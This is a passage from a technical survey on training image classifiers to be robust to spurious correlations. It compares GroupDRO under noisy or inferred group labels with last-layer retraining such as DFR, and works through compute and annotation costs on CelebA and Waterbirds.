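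Suppose a minority group has a loss of 1.0 and the majority group in the same class has a loss of 0.1. If half of the examples labelled as minority really belong to the majority, GroupDRO computes a loss of 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 for the labelled minority group.

More generally, let $\rho$ be the share of true minority examples among those labelled as minority, and $\varepsilon$ their share among those labelled as majority. If wrong labels fall equally on easy and hard examples, the losses $\tilde L$ of the labelled groups differ by

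$$\tilde L_{\min} - \tilde L_{\mathrm{maj}} = (\rho - \varepsilon)\,(L_{\min} - L_{\mathrm{maj}}).$$

With 5% of the Waterbirds background labels wrong, $\rho$ is about 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ is close to zero, so the difference is about half its true value. At a step size of 0.1, the minority group's weight relative to the majority's would grow by about 5% per step instead of 9%.

However, the difference keeps its sign and disappears only when the true losses are equal, so GroupDRO can keep moving weight to the labelled minority group and partly compensate for the wrong labels. With $\rho = 0.5$, downsampling leaves the true minority with about 25% of its class's weight, but GroupDRO can raise this to almost 50% by ignoring the labelled majority group. With $\rho = 0.33$, no weighting of the labelled groups can give the true minority more than 33%.

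*BARACK* derives a related formula for random errors, in which a predicted group's loss is a weighted average of the true group's loss and the average loss that ERM minimizes. GroupDRO should then do no worse than ERM, apart from sampling error. The derivation treats the wrongly labelled examples as a random draw from all the other groups. This assumption is exact for two groups, but on Waterbirds the wrongly labelled examples all come from the same class.

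The paper also gives a bound that holds even when the errors aren't random. If the group predictor's error rate is at most $r$ in every group, the worst-group loss exceeds the best possible by at most a term that grows like $r/q$, where $q$ is the share of the smallest group. On CelebA, $r$ is 14.1% and $q$ is 0.9%, so the ratio is about 16 and the bound is too loose to guarantee anything.

### Predicting the groups from a few annotated examples

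In practice the labels worked much better than this bound suggests. *BARACK* runs GroupDRO on the whole training set with the predicted groups. Its predictor receives the class as well as the image, so it only has to distinguish the groups within one class. Removing the class from the predictor's input lowered final WGA on every dataset, often by ten points or more.

The table gives results with 32 annotated examples per group for training and another 32 per group for validation. U-MNIST and U-CIFAR10 have rare groups but no spurious feature. In U-MNIST, the task is to classify whether a digit is below 5, and 8s are rare. In U-CIFAR10, the task is to separate animals from vehicles, and aeroplanes are rare.

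| | U-MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | U-CIFAR10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct group labels, average | 94.6% | 93.1% | 89.4% | 83.5% |
| Correct group labels, worst group | 87.7% | 91.5% | 85.9% | 67.9% |
| WGA, ERM | 93.4% | 60.6% | 39.7% | 88.4% |
| WGA, GroupDRO on the annotated examples only | 85.4% | 86.9% | 76.6% | 88.6% |
| WGA, GroupDRO on predicted groups | 96.9% | 89.6% | 83.8% | 94.5% |
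| WGA, GroupDRO on true groups | 98.6% | 90.9% | 89.3% | 97.0% |

A second experiment tested whether it matters which images the predictor gets wrong. It randomly flipped true group labels until the errors between groups matched the predictor's, then ran GroupDRO with the resulting labels. The paper plots the results without giving numerical values. In most settings, WGA was close to that from training with predicted groups. The exception was U-MNIST with few annotated examples, where the predictor's errors lowered WGA more than random flips did.

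Using predicted instead of true group labels lowered WGA by 1.3 points on Waterbirds, where about 7% of the predicted labels were wrong, and by 5.5 points on CelebA, where about 11% were. In the experiments of LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, class balancing alone brought a fully trained network to 74.1% on CelebA, so the 5.5-point loss is more substantial than a comparison with ERM's 39.7% suggests. Relative to the class-balanced result, the predicted labels kept about two thirds of the gain from true group labels, though the 74.1% comes from a different training set-up.

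More accurate labels helped most when annotations were very scarce. With eight examples per group on U-CIFAR10, the predictor labeled 42.9% of its worst group correctly. Semi-supervised training, which also learns from the images without group labels, raised this to 83.7%, and final WGA rose from 90.4% to 94.0%.

### Spreading annotations with SSA

*Spread Spurious Attribute* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2022) bases its method, SSA, on semi-supervised labelling. SSA trains a predictor of the spurious attribute instead of the group, so on CelebA the predictor can learn from all men, not only blond ones. A random 5% of the validation set contains about nine blond men but more than 400 men in total.

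The predictor also trains on unannotated images, using its own prediction as the label whenever its confidence passes a threshold. Majority images pass a fixed threshold much sooner, which would bias the predictor towards them. SSA therefore fixes the threshold for the smallest group only, and sets the others so every group contributes about the same number of images. It also divides the training set into parts so the predictor never labels an image it has trained on. GroupDRO then trains on the labelled images.

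With the whole validation set annotated, SSA reached 89.0% on Waterbirds and 89.8% on CelebA. With 5% annotated (60 images for Waterbirds and 993 for CelebA), it reached 87.1% and 86.7%. JTT, which uses the same annotations only to choose its settings, reached 76.0% and 82.2%.

### Probabilities instead of labels

SSA gives each image one group, however unsure the predictor is. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, Ghosal and Li keep the predictor's uncertainty. Their method, PG-DRO, gives image $i$ a probability $\hat Q_{ig}$ of belonging to group $g$, which is zero for groups in other classes, and minimizes

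$$\max_g \left\{ \frac{1}{\tilde n_g}\sum_{i} \hat Q_{ig}\,\ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_g}} \right\}, \qquad \tilde n_g = \sum_i \hat Q_{ig}.$$

An image with a 60% chance of a land background counts 0.6 towards one group and 0.4 towards the other. The last term gives extra weight to small groups, as in ordinary GroupDRO.

A lemma in *BARACK* helps explain when this should work. If the probabilities are the true group probabilities given the image and its class, the expected loss of a group formed from them equals the loss of the true group. The mixture problem then disappears, even though every image's group label is uncertain. Hard labels have this property only if the predictor makes no mistakes.

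The probabilities a labeller assigns in practice can be far from the true ones. If a labeller gives each of CelebA's 22,880 blond women a 2% chance of being a man, the women add a total weight of 458 to the blond men group, which has 1,387 true members, and make up a quarter of it. CLIP's probabilities also depend on a temperature that someone has to choose.

Ghosal and Li compared hard and soft labels from the same kinds of labeller and reported each labeller's accuracy in each Waterbirds group. The next table shows what the two labelled minority groups contained, calculated from these accuracies and the group sizes. CLIP used no annotations, and the other labellers used all or 5% of the validation set.

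| Labeller | Correct labels | True members of "waterbird on land" | True members of "landbird on water" | WGA, hard labels | WGA, soft labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Annotated training set | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90.7% | – |
| CLIP | 97.0% | 72% | 63% | 87.6% | 89.4% |
| Supervised, all | 95.6% | 63% | 51% | 88.0% | 91.0% |
| SSA, all | 95.1% | 58% | 49% | 89.0% | 91.0% |
| Supervised, 5% | 89.9% | 35% | 32% | 87.5% | 89.2% |
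| SSA, 5% | 86.3% | 42% | 23% | 87.1% | 89.2% |

GroupDRO tolerated these errors well. When SSA inferred the labels using 60 annotated images, fewer than half of the images in either labelled minority group belonged there, but WGA was only 3.6 points lower than with true labels. CLIP gave the purest minority groups but not the best WGA. It also missed nine of the 56 waterbirds on land, while the other labellers missed between two and five. GroupDRO's WGA varied by about a point between runs, so the ranking of the labellers by WGA means little.

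Soft labels added 1.7 to 3.0 points on Waterbirds and up to 1.9 on CelebA. The Waterbirds gain appears with every labeller, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. On CelebA, hard labels already reached 86.7% to 89.8%, compared with 88.7% ± 1.5 for GroupDRO with true labels, so soft labels had little room for improvement.

On MultiNLI, PG-DRO reached 78.9%, SSA 76.6% and GroupDRO with true labels 77.5%. On CivilComments, they reached 73.6%, 69.9% and 69.1%. The text results are weaker evidence for soft labels because Ghosal and Li took SSA's figures from its own paper, so PG-DRO and SSA also differ in labeller and training runs. Ambiguous groups can't explain the MultiNLI result, since a sentence either contains one of the negation words or doesn't.

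### Preparing for the worst assignment

*Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* avoids predicting groups at all, partly because guessing a person's gender or race can violate their privacy. Its method, Worst-off DRO, trains against the most damaging assignment of the unannotated examples:

$$\min_\theta \max_q \max_{\hat g \in \mathcal{C}} \; \sum_g q_g\, \frac{\sum_i \hat g_{ig}\, \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)}{\sum_i \hat g_{ig}}.$$

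The set $\mathcal{C}$ contains the assignments that agree with the known labels and give each group roughly its known share of the data. If the true assignment is in $\mathcal{C}$, this objective is an upper bound on GroupDRO's, so lowering it limits the true worst-group loss.

However, the bound is loose because the inner maximization puts the examples with the highest loss into groups with high weight and a small share, whether or not those examples resemble the groups' known members. The limits on group shares are also loose if they come from the annotated examples. By the paper's inequality, 508 annotated Waterbirds images determine a group's share only to within about six percentage points with 95% confidence, and waterbirds on land make up only 1.2%.

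With about 10% of the training set annotated, Worst-off DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 65% on Waterbirds and 49% on CelebA. ERM reached 60% and 45%, and GroupDRO with all the true group labels reached 83% and 80%. BARACK, which trains on predicted groups, reached 83.8% on CelebA with 128 annotated training images, compared with 8,030 for Worst-off DRO. Worst-off DRO's figures are probably lower partly because its settings had to do well on average accuracy first, but the 35-point gap on CelebA suggests that training on a rough guess at the groups helps much more than guarding against every possible guess.

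### More precise groups without annotations

The value of better labels is the premise of Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*. They train a classifier for the spurious attribute on frozen features, without any group labels. It predicts an attribute $\hat a$ that should go with the class $y$ in the training set but go with it less, or differently, in a second dataset:

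$$\max\; I(y;\hat a) + \gamma\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\mathrm{train}}(y \mid \hat a)\,\big\|\,P_{\mathrm{comp}}(y \mid \hat a)\big),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable tells about another, and $P_{\mathrm{comp}}$ refers to the comparison data.

On Waterbirds, 85% of the training images with a water background show a waterbird, but only 22% of those in the validation set do. The second term is therefore large if $\hat a$ follows the background, and zero if it follows the bird, because the class is then equally certain in both sets.

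Han and Zou report that their method infers groups with higher precision and recall than earlier methods and improves WGA with all four retraining methods they tried, including GroupDRO. With Mixup, training on their labels nearly matched training on true ones. But their method requires comparison data with different group proportions, and among the four benchmarks only Waterbirds has such a validation set. They suggest resampling the training data unevenly instead, which helps only if the resampling happens to change the group proportions.

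### Wrong class labels

Wrong group labels lower the measured loss of a minority group, whereas wrong class labels raise it. If 20% of a group's examples have the wrong one of two classes, even the best possible classifier has an average loss of 0.50 on that group, while its loss on clean groups can approach zero. GroupDRO then keeps increasing the weight on a group that it can't improve.

Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021) showed this in *Focus on the Common Good* with a linear classifier and three groups of 450, 450 and 100 examples. They flipped 20% of the class labels in the first group, and GroupDRO ended up training only on that group. Their method, common gradient descent (CGD), gives more weight to groups whose gradients also lower the loss of the other groups. Its worst-group test loss was 0.25, compared with 0.35 for GroupDRO. In a similar test with digit images and a ResNet-18,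 WGA was 88.8% for CGD and 85.9% for GroupDRO.

CGD also beat GroupDRO by about four points on both Waterbirds and CelebA, but it needs group labels too, and Piratla and colleagues leave noisy group labels to future work. Class-label noise is a practical concern on CelebA because blond hair is hard to label consistently.

The source of the group labels affects this risk. If the groups come from a classifier's mistakes, examples with wrong class labels collect in the minority group, as they do with RAD-UW, and GroupDRO would concentrate on them. Group labels from captions or CLIP depend on the background or the person's gender, so wrong class labels should be less concentrated in one group. They can still matter in a small group. For example, a dark-haired man mislabeled as blond enters the smallest group in CelebA even if his gender label is right.

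### Full training and last-layer retraining under the same noise

None of the studies described so far compares GroupDRO with last-layer retraining on the same noisy group labels at several noise levels. Zhu and colleagues come closest by comparing last-layer and full training on PPA's inferred groups, but they used only one set of labels, and a loss with fixed group adjustments instead of GroupDRO.

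An indirect comparison is possible on CelebA and Waterbirds. The first CelebA row is Stromberg and colleagues' main result for downsampling, and the second is their appendix run, which averages over ten subsets. The first Waterbirds row is for a last layer that LaBonte and colleagues fitted to data in which each minority group had the share it would have with 5% labelling errors.

| Dataset | Retraining | Wrong group labels | WGA, correct labels | WGA, wrong labels | Loss in points |
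|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CelebA | last layer, main run | 10% | 86.1% | 83.0% | 3.1 |
| CelebA | last layer, appendix run | 10% | 87.3% | 79.2% | 8.1 |
| CelebA | GroupDRO, *BARACK* | 11% | 89.3% | 83.8% | 5.5 |
| Waterbirds | last layer, simulated | 5% | 90.4% | 83.2% | 7.2 |
| Waterbirds | GroupDRO, SSA's labels | 5% | 90.7% | 89.0% | 1.7 |
| Waterbirds | GroupDRO, supervised labels | 4% | 90.7% | 88.0% | 2.7 |
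| Waterbirds | GroupDRO, *BARACK* | 7% | 90.9% | 89.6% | 1.3 |

On CelebA, GroupDRO's loss falls between the two last-layer results, so these figures don't favour either method. On Waterbirds, GroupDRO lost two to five times less than last-layer retraining. The mixture argument may explain this, since GroupDRO can raise the weight of a contaminated group and downsampling can't. But the last-layer figure comes from changing the mix of images, not from flipping labels. Stromberg and colleagues' Waterbirds test can't provide the missing comparison, because their held-out set was already balanced.

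Stromberg and colleagues also chose their settings on more annotated data, about 9,900 correctly labelled CelebA images, while BARACK used 128 for validation, only 32 of them blond men. GroupDRO might have lost less on CelebA with a larger clean set for tuning. It also used the full training set in every row, so it was trained on far more true minority images than a last layer fitted to a few hundred images.

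Last-layer retraining could also be applied to a network trained by GroupDRO with wrong group labels. Izmailov and colleagues found that GroupDRO with correct group labels learns features about as good as ERM's. If this also holds with noisy labels, the damage should be mostly in the last layer, and refitting that layer on a small, correctly labelled held-out set should repair most of it. None of these studies tried this.

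## Compute and labelling costs worked out on CelebA

CelebA is a good dataset for comparing compute and labelling requirements because it is large enough for full training to take hours, and because true group labels raise WGA well above what class balancing achieves. It has 162,770 training images and 19,867 validation images. The published settings include most of the numbers needed to estimate these requirements for GroupDRO and DFR.

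### Counting forward passes

A convenient unit of cost is one forward pass, the computation a ResNet-50 needs to turn one image into features and scores. Training also needs a backward pass to compute the gradients, which takes roughly twice as much work, so each training image costs about three units per epoch. With $N$ training images, $E$ epochs and $K$ settings to try, full retraining costs

$$C_{\mathrm{full}} = N \times E \times (1 + 2) \times K.$$

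Kim and colleagues trained GroupDRO on CelebA for 50 epochs, which takes 162,770 × 50 × 3, or 24.4 million units. Trying ten combinations of learning rate, weight decay and group adjustment would take 244 million units. On a GPU that runs 1,000 forward passes a second, one combination takes 6.8 hours and ten take almost three days.

Last-layer retraining needs one forward pass for each of $M$ held-out images, plus $R$ logistic regressions that cost $c$ units each:

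$$C_{\mathrm{last}} = M + R \times c.$$

For DFR on CelebA, $M$ is 19,867. Kirichenko and colleagues try seven strengths of the L1 penalty and average ten fits for the final layer, which makes 17 regressions, or 80 if they also average ten fits for each strength. Each fit uses 728 images (four groups of 182) with 2,048 features per image, so a gradient step takes about 3 million multiplications, while a forward pass through a ResNet-50 takes about 4 billion. At 1,000 steps per fit, $c$ is about 0.75, and all 80 regressions take 60 units. The total is just under 20,000 units, or 20 seconds on the same GPU. One GroupDRO run takes about 1,200 times as much compute, and a search over ten settings takes 12,000 times as much.

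A two-class last layer has about 4,100 of a ResNet-50's 23.5 million weights, or 0.017%, and Zhu and colleagues report that PPA trains less than 0.01% of CLIP's weights. DFR needs about 0.08% of the computation of a GroupDRO run, almost five times its share of the weights, because the frozen network still has to process every image once.

### Paying for the trained network

The 1,200-fold saving applies only if the network is already trained. Kirichenko and colleagues trained their CelebA network by ERM for 50 epochs, which takes the same 24.4 million units of compute as one GroupDRO run. Starting from ImageNet weights, DFR therefore takes about 24.4 million units and GroupDRO takes $K$ times that. DFR uses about a tenth of the compute if GroupDRO needs ten settings, but saves nothing if it needs only one.

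GroupDRO needs a search on CelebA, because with default settings it did no better than ERM. DFR depends much less on how the network was trained. Kirichenko and colleagues tried four combinations of weight decay and data augmentation on CelebA, and WGA after the refit stayed between 85.6% and 88.3%. Training one network without a search would therefore have lowered WGA by at most about three points.

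Shorter training could reduce compute further. Izmailov and colleagues found that five epochs of ERM were enough for near-optimal WGA after a refit, and five epochs on CelebA take 2.4 million units. GroupDRO can also benefit from stopping early, but finding the right epoch usually requires group labels.

### Measured running times

Qiu and colleagues timed AFR and JTT on the same Nvidia RTX 8000 GPU and took the timings for Correct-N-Contrast from its own paper. The table gives averages over their benchmarks.

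| Method | What it retrains after the first network | Extra time over ERM | Total, in ERM runs |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| AFR | last layer | 6% | 1.06 |
| JTT | whole network | 205% | 3.05 |
| Correct-N-Contrast | whole network | 550% | 6.5 |

AFR's average overhead of 6% includes computing and storing the features, after which refitting the last layer takes less than a minute. Counting forward passes suggests a smaller overhead on CelebA. AFR trains its network there for 20 epochs on 80% of the training images, which takes 7.8 million units, and extracting features for the other 20% and the validation set adds 0.7%. The average is probably higher because the text networks train for only three to five epochs, so one extra pass over the held-out data is a larger share of the total. The count also leaves out the time spent loading data.

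JTT trains two networks but takes three times as long as ERM. Qiu and colleagues explain that the first network converges slowly under heavy regularization and that the second trains on extra copies of every misclassified example. The ratio also depends on how long the ERM network trains. On CelebA, JTT's two stages take 51 epochs, while AFR's first network takes 20 and the network that Kirichenko and colleagues used takes 50. JTT's overhead would look much smaller compared with the 50-epoch run.

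Last-layer methods save more compute during tuning than in a single run. Qiu and colleagues searched ten values of $\gamma$ and three penalty strengths on CelebA. All 30 settings reuse one trained network, so the search takes less than half an hour. JTT would have to retrain its second network for each setting.

The often-quoted "minutes on a single GPU" for DFR refers to ImageNet, where Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a last layer to 1.2 million stylized images after extracting the features. A balanced CelebA subset is about 1,600 times smaller, so nearly all the time on CelebA goes into the forward passes that extract the features.

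### Group labels by hand, by CLIP and by language model

GroupDRO needs a group label for every training image and, for tuning, every validation image, a total of 182,637. DFR needs only the 19,867 validation labels. Hair colour is already labelled, so the annotator only has to judge gender. At five seconds per image, labelling takes 254 hours for GroupDRO and 28 for DFR.

DFR can work with fewer labels. Only the blond images need to be labelled in full, because they include the rare group. Labelling all 3,056 of them and about 400 others would take under five hours and give 182 images in each group, enough for one balanced subset. Averaging over ten different subsets would need more images from the large groups.

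The next table compares a human labeller with two automatic ones. The CLIP row is based on an image encoder that needs 20 times the computation of a ResNet-50, which is roughly right for ViT-L/14. The last row is based on a vision-language model that uses 500 tokens per image, at the average price per token that Ghosh and colleagues paid for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Labeller | Training and validation images (GroupDRO) | Validation images only (DFR) |
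|---|---:|---:|
| person, 5 seconds per image | 254 hours | 28 hours |
| CLIP, 20 units per image | 61 minutes of GPU time | 7 minutes of GPU time |
| vision-language model, 500 tokens per image | about $390 | about $43 |

Automatic labelling saves more for GroupDRO, because GroupDRO needs nine times as many labels. With human annotators, the cost of labels alone can be a reason to choose DFR. With CLIP, labelling every image takes about 15% as much compute as one GroupDRO run, so the main remaining difference between the methods is training compute. For DFR, CLIP's seven minutes of labelling would far exceed the roughly 20 seconds that everything else takes.

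LADDER needs more compute than DFR because the classifier and CLIP both have to process every training image to fit its map from the classifier's features to CLIP's space. With the same CLIP encoder, this takes 3.4 million units, about 170 times DFR's total but only 14% of one GroupDRO run. A linear map could probably be fitted on a sample of the images with much less compute.

The language model accounts for a small part of LADDER's cost because it reads retrieved sentences instead of images. For photographs, it receives 200 sentences regardless of the dataset's size. Ghosh and colleagues put the total cost at about $28 in their introduction, but an appendix table gives much lower figures for generating hypotheses on all six datasets.

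| Language model | Cost | Tokens read and written | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 70B | $0.05 | 36,864 | $1.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $0.17 | 39,361 | $4.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $0.32 | 38,250 | $8.4 |
| GPT-4o | $2.51 | 37,501 | $67 |
| All four | $3.05 | 151,976 | $20 |

The $28 may include repeated runs, since the paper covers more than 200 classifiers. The GPT-4o cost also looks odd, because it is 15 times Claude's for slightly fewer tokens. Either way, the amounts are tiny compared with the cost of 28 hours of human labelling.

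Captions can cost more than hypotheses because their number grows with the dataset. LADDER draws its sentences from captions of the validation images, and CelebA has 19,867 of these. Open captioning models need only GPU time, while OpenAI charges for every image GPT-4o captions. At a tenth of a cent per image, GPT-4o captions for CelebA would cost about $20 and give a WGA 1.4 points higher than BLIP's captions.

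### Held-out images and extra heads

Last-layer methods hold out images that could have helped train the network. AFR holds out a fifth of the training set, so on CelebA it learns features from about 1,110 blond men instead of 1,387. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this may weaken the features slightly, but report that the exact split matters little.

DFR takes its held-out images from the validation set, which the published GroupDRO runs use only for tuning. Adding those images to GroupDRO's training data would give it 182 more blond men, an increase of 13%, but GroupDRO would then need other labelled images for tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone with group-labelled data should use it for fitting the model as well as for tuning. That argument applies to GroupDRO too, so a comparison on equal data would let both methods train on these images.

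LADDER's separate heads add almost no computation at test time. Choosing a head takes one dot product per hypothesis with the 2,048 features, and CLIP does not have to run again. However, separate heads are harder to evaluate. If ten heads shared the 180 blond men in the CelebA test set equally, each would predict for only 18, too few to tell whether any one head works. PPA avoids this problem by adding its group weights into a single layer.

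### Tuning without true group labels

Most methods in both regimes, including those that infer the groups for training, still choose their settings by WGA on a validation set with true group labels. A captioner may remove the need for group labels on the 162,770 training images but still leave someone to annotate the 19,867 validation images. The loss in WGA from skipping the validation labels varies widely between methods.

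| Method on CelebA | WGA with tuning | WGA without tuning |
|---|---:|---:|
| GroupDRO (Sagawa and colleagues) | 86.7% | 41.1% with default settings |
| AFR | 82.0% | 61.0% to 81.1%, depending on $\gamma$ |
| DFR | 88.3% | 86.0% with no L1 penalty |

DFR has only one setting to tune, and removing the penalty lowers its score by about two points. That makes it the safest choice without a tuning set, although here it was still fit with true group labels. GroupDRO depends on tuning the most, so it still needs annotation even when its training labels are inferred.

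For AFR, reusing a value of $\gamma$ from another dataset is a poor substitute for tuning. Of the four fixed values that Qiu and colleagues tested, 4 was the best on Waterbirds but gave 72.1% WGA on CelebA, nine points below the best value there. The best on CelebA was 2, which gave 76.2% on Waterbirds, eight points below the best. With $\gamma$ still tuned, removing early stopping lowered WGA on CelebA by only two points, and removing the penalty lowered it by less than one.

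Without a known shortcut, there are no groups to tune on. AFR does little harm in such cases, where there may be no shortcut to correct. Qiu and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10, where they knew of no spurious feature, and it reached 89.3% worst-class accuracy, against 89.6% for ERM. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides from several hospitals, AFR gained 2.1 points on the hospitals used in training and lost 1.2 on a new one.

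Class labels can sometimes replace group labels in tuning. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues found that tuning on worst-class accuracy led to the same settings as tuning on WGA when they balanced classes in full training. LaBonte and colleagues refitted the last layer without any group labels, even for tuning, and reached 74.1% WGA on CelebA, about 14 points below tuned DFR.

The remaining option is to tune on inferred groups. LADDER comes closest to this, and its result on CelebA is encouraging, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of the tuning set.

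Using inferred groups can also lead to choosing the wrong network. In the earlier example, CLIP's inferred group of blond men in the validation set has 178 men and 66 women. Suppose network A classifies 80% of the blond men and 95% of the blond women correctly, and network B classifies 83% and 86%. On the inferred group, A's accuracy is 84.1% and B's is 83.8%, so A looks slightly better, though its true WGA is three points lower. Even with the true labels, the comparison would be unreliable, because an accuracy of 83% on 182 men has a standard error of 2.8 points. If the networks differed by more, the labelling errors usually wouldn't change which one ranked higher.

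A person could remove most of this error by checking the 244 images that CLIP labels as blond men. At five seconds per image, this would take about 20 minutes, compared with 28 hours for the whole validation set. This check would miss only the four men whom CLIP labels as women.
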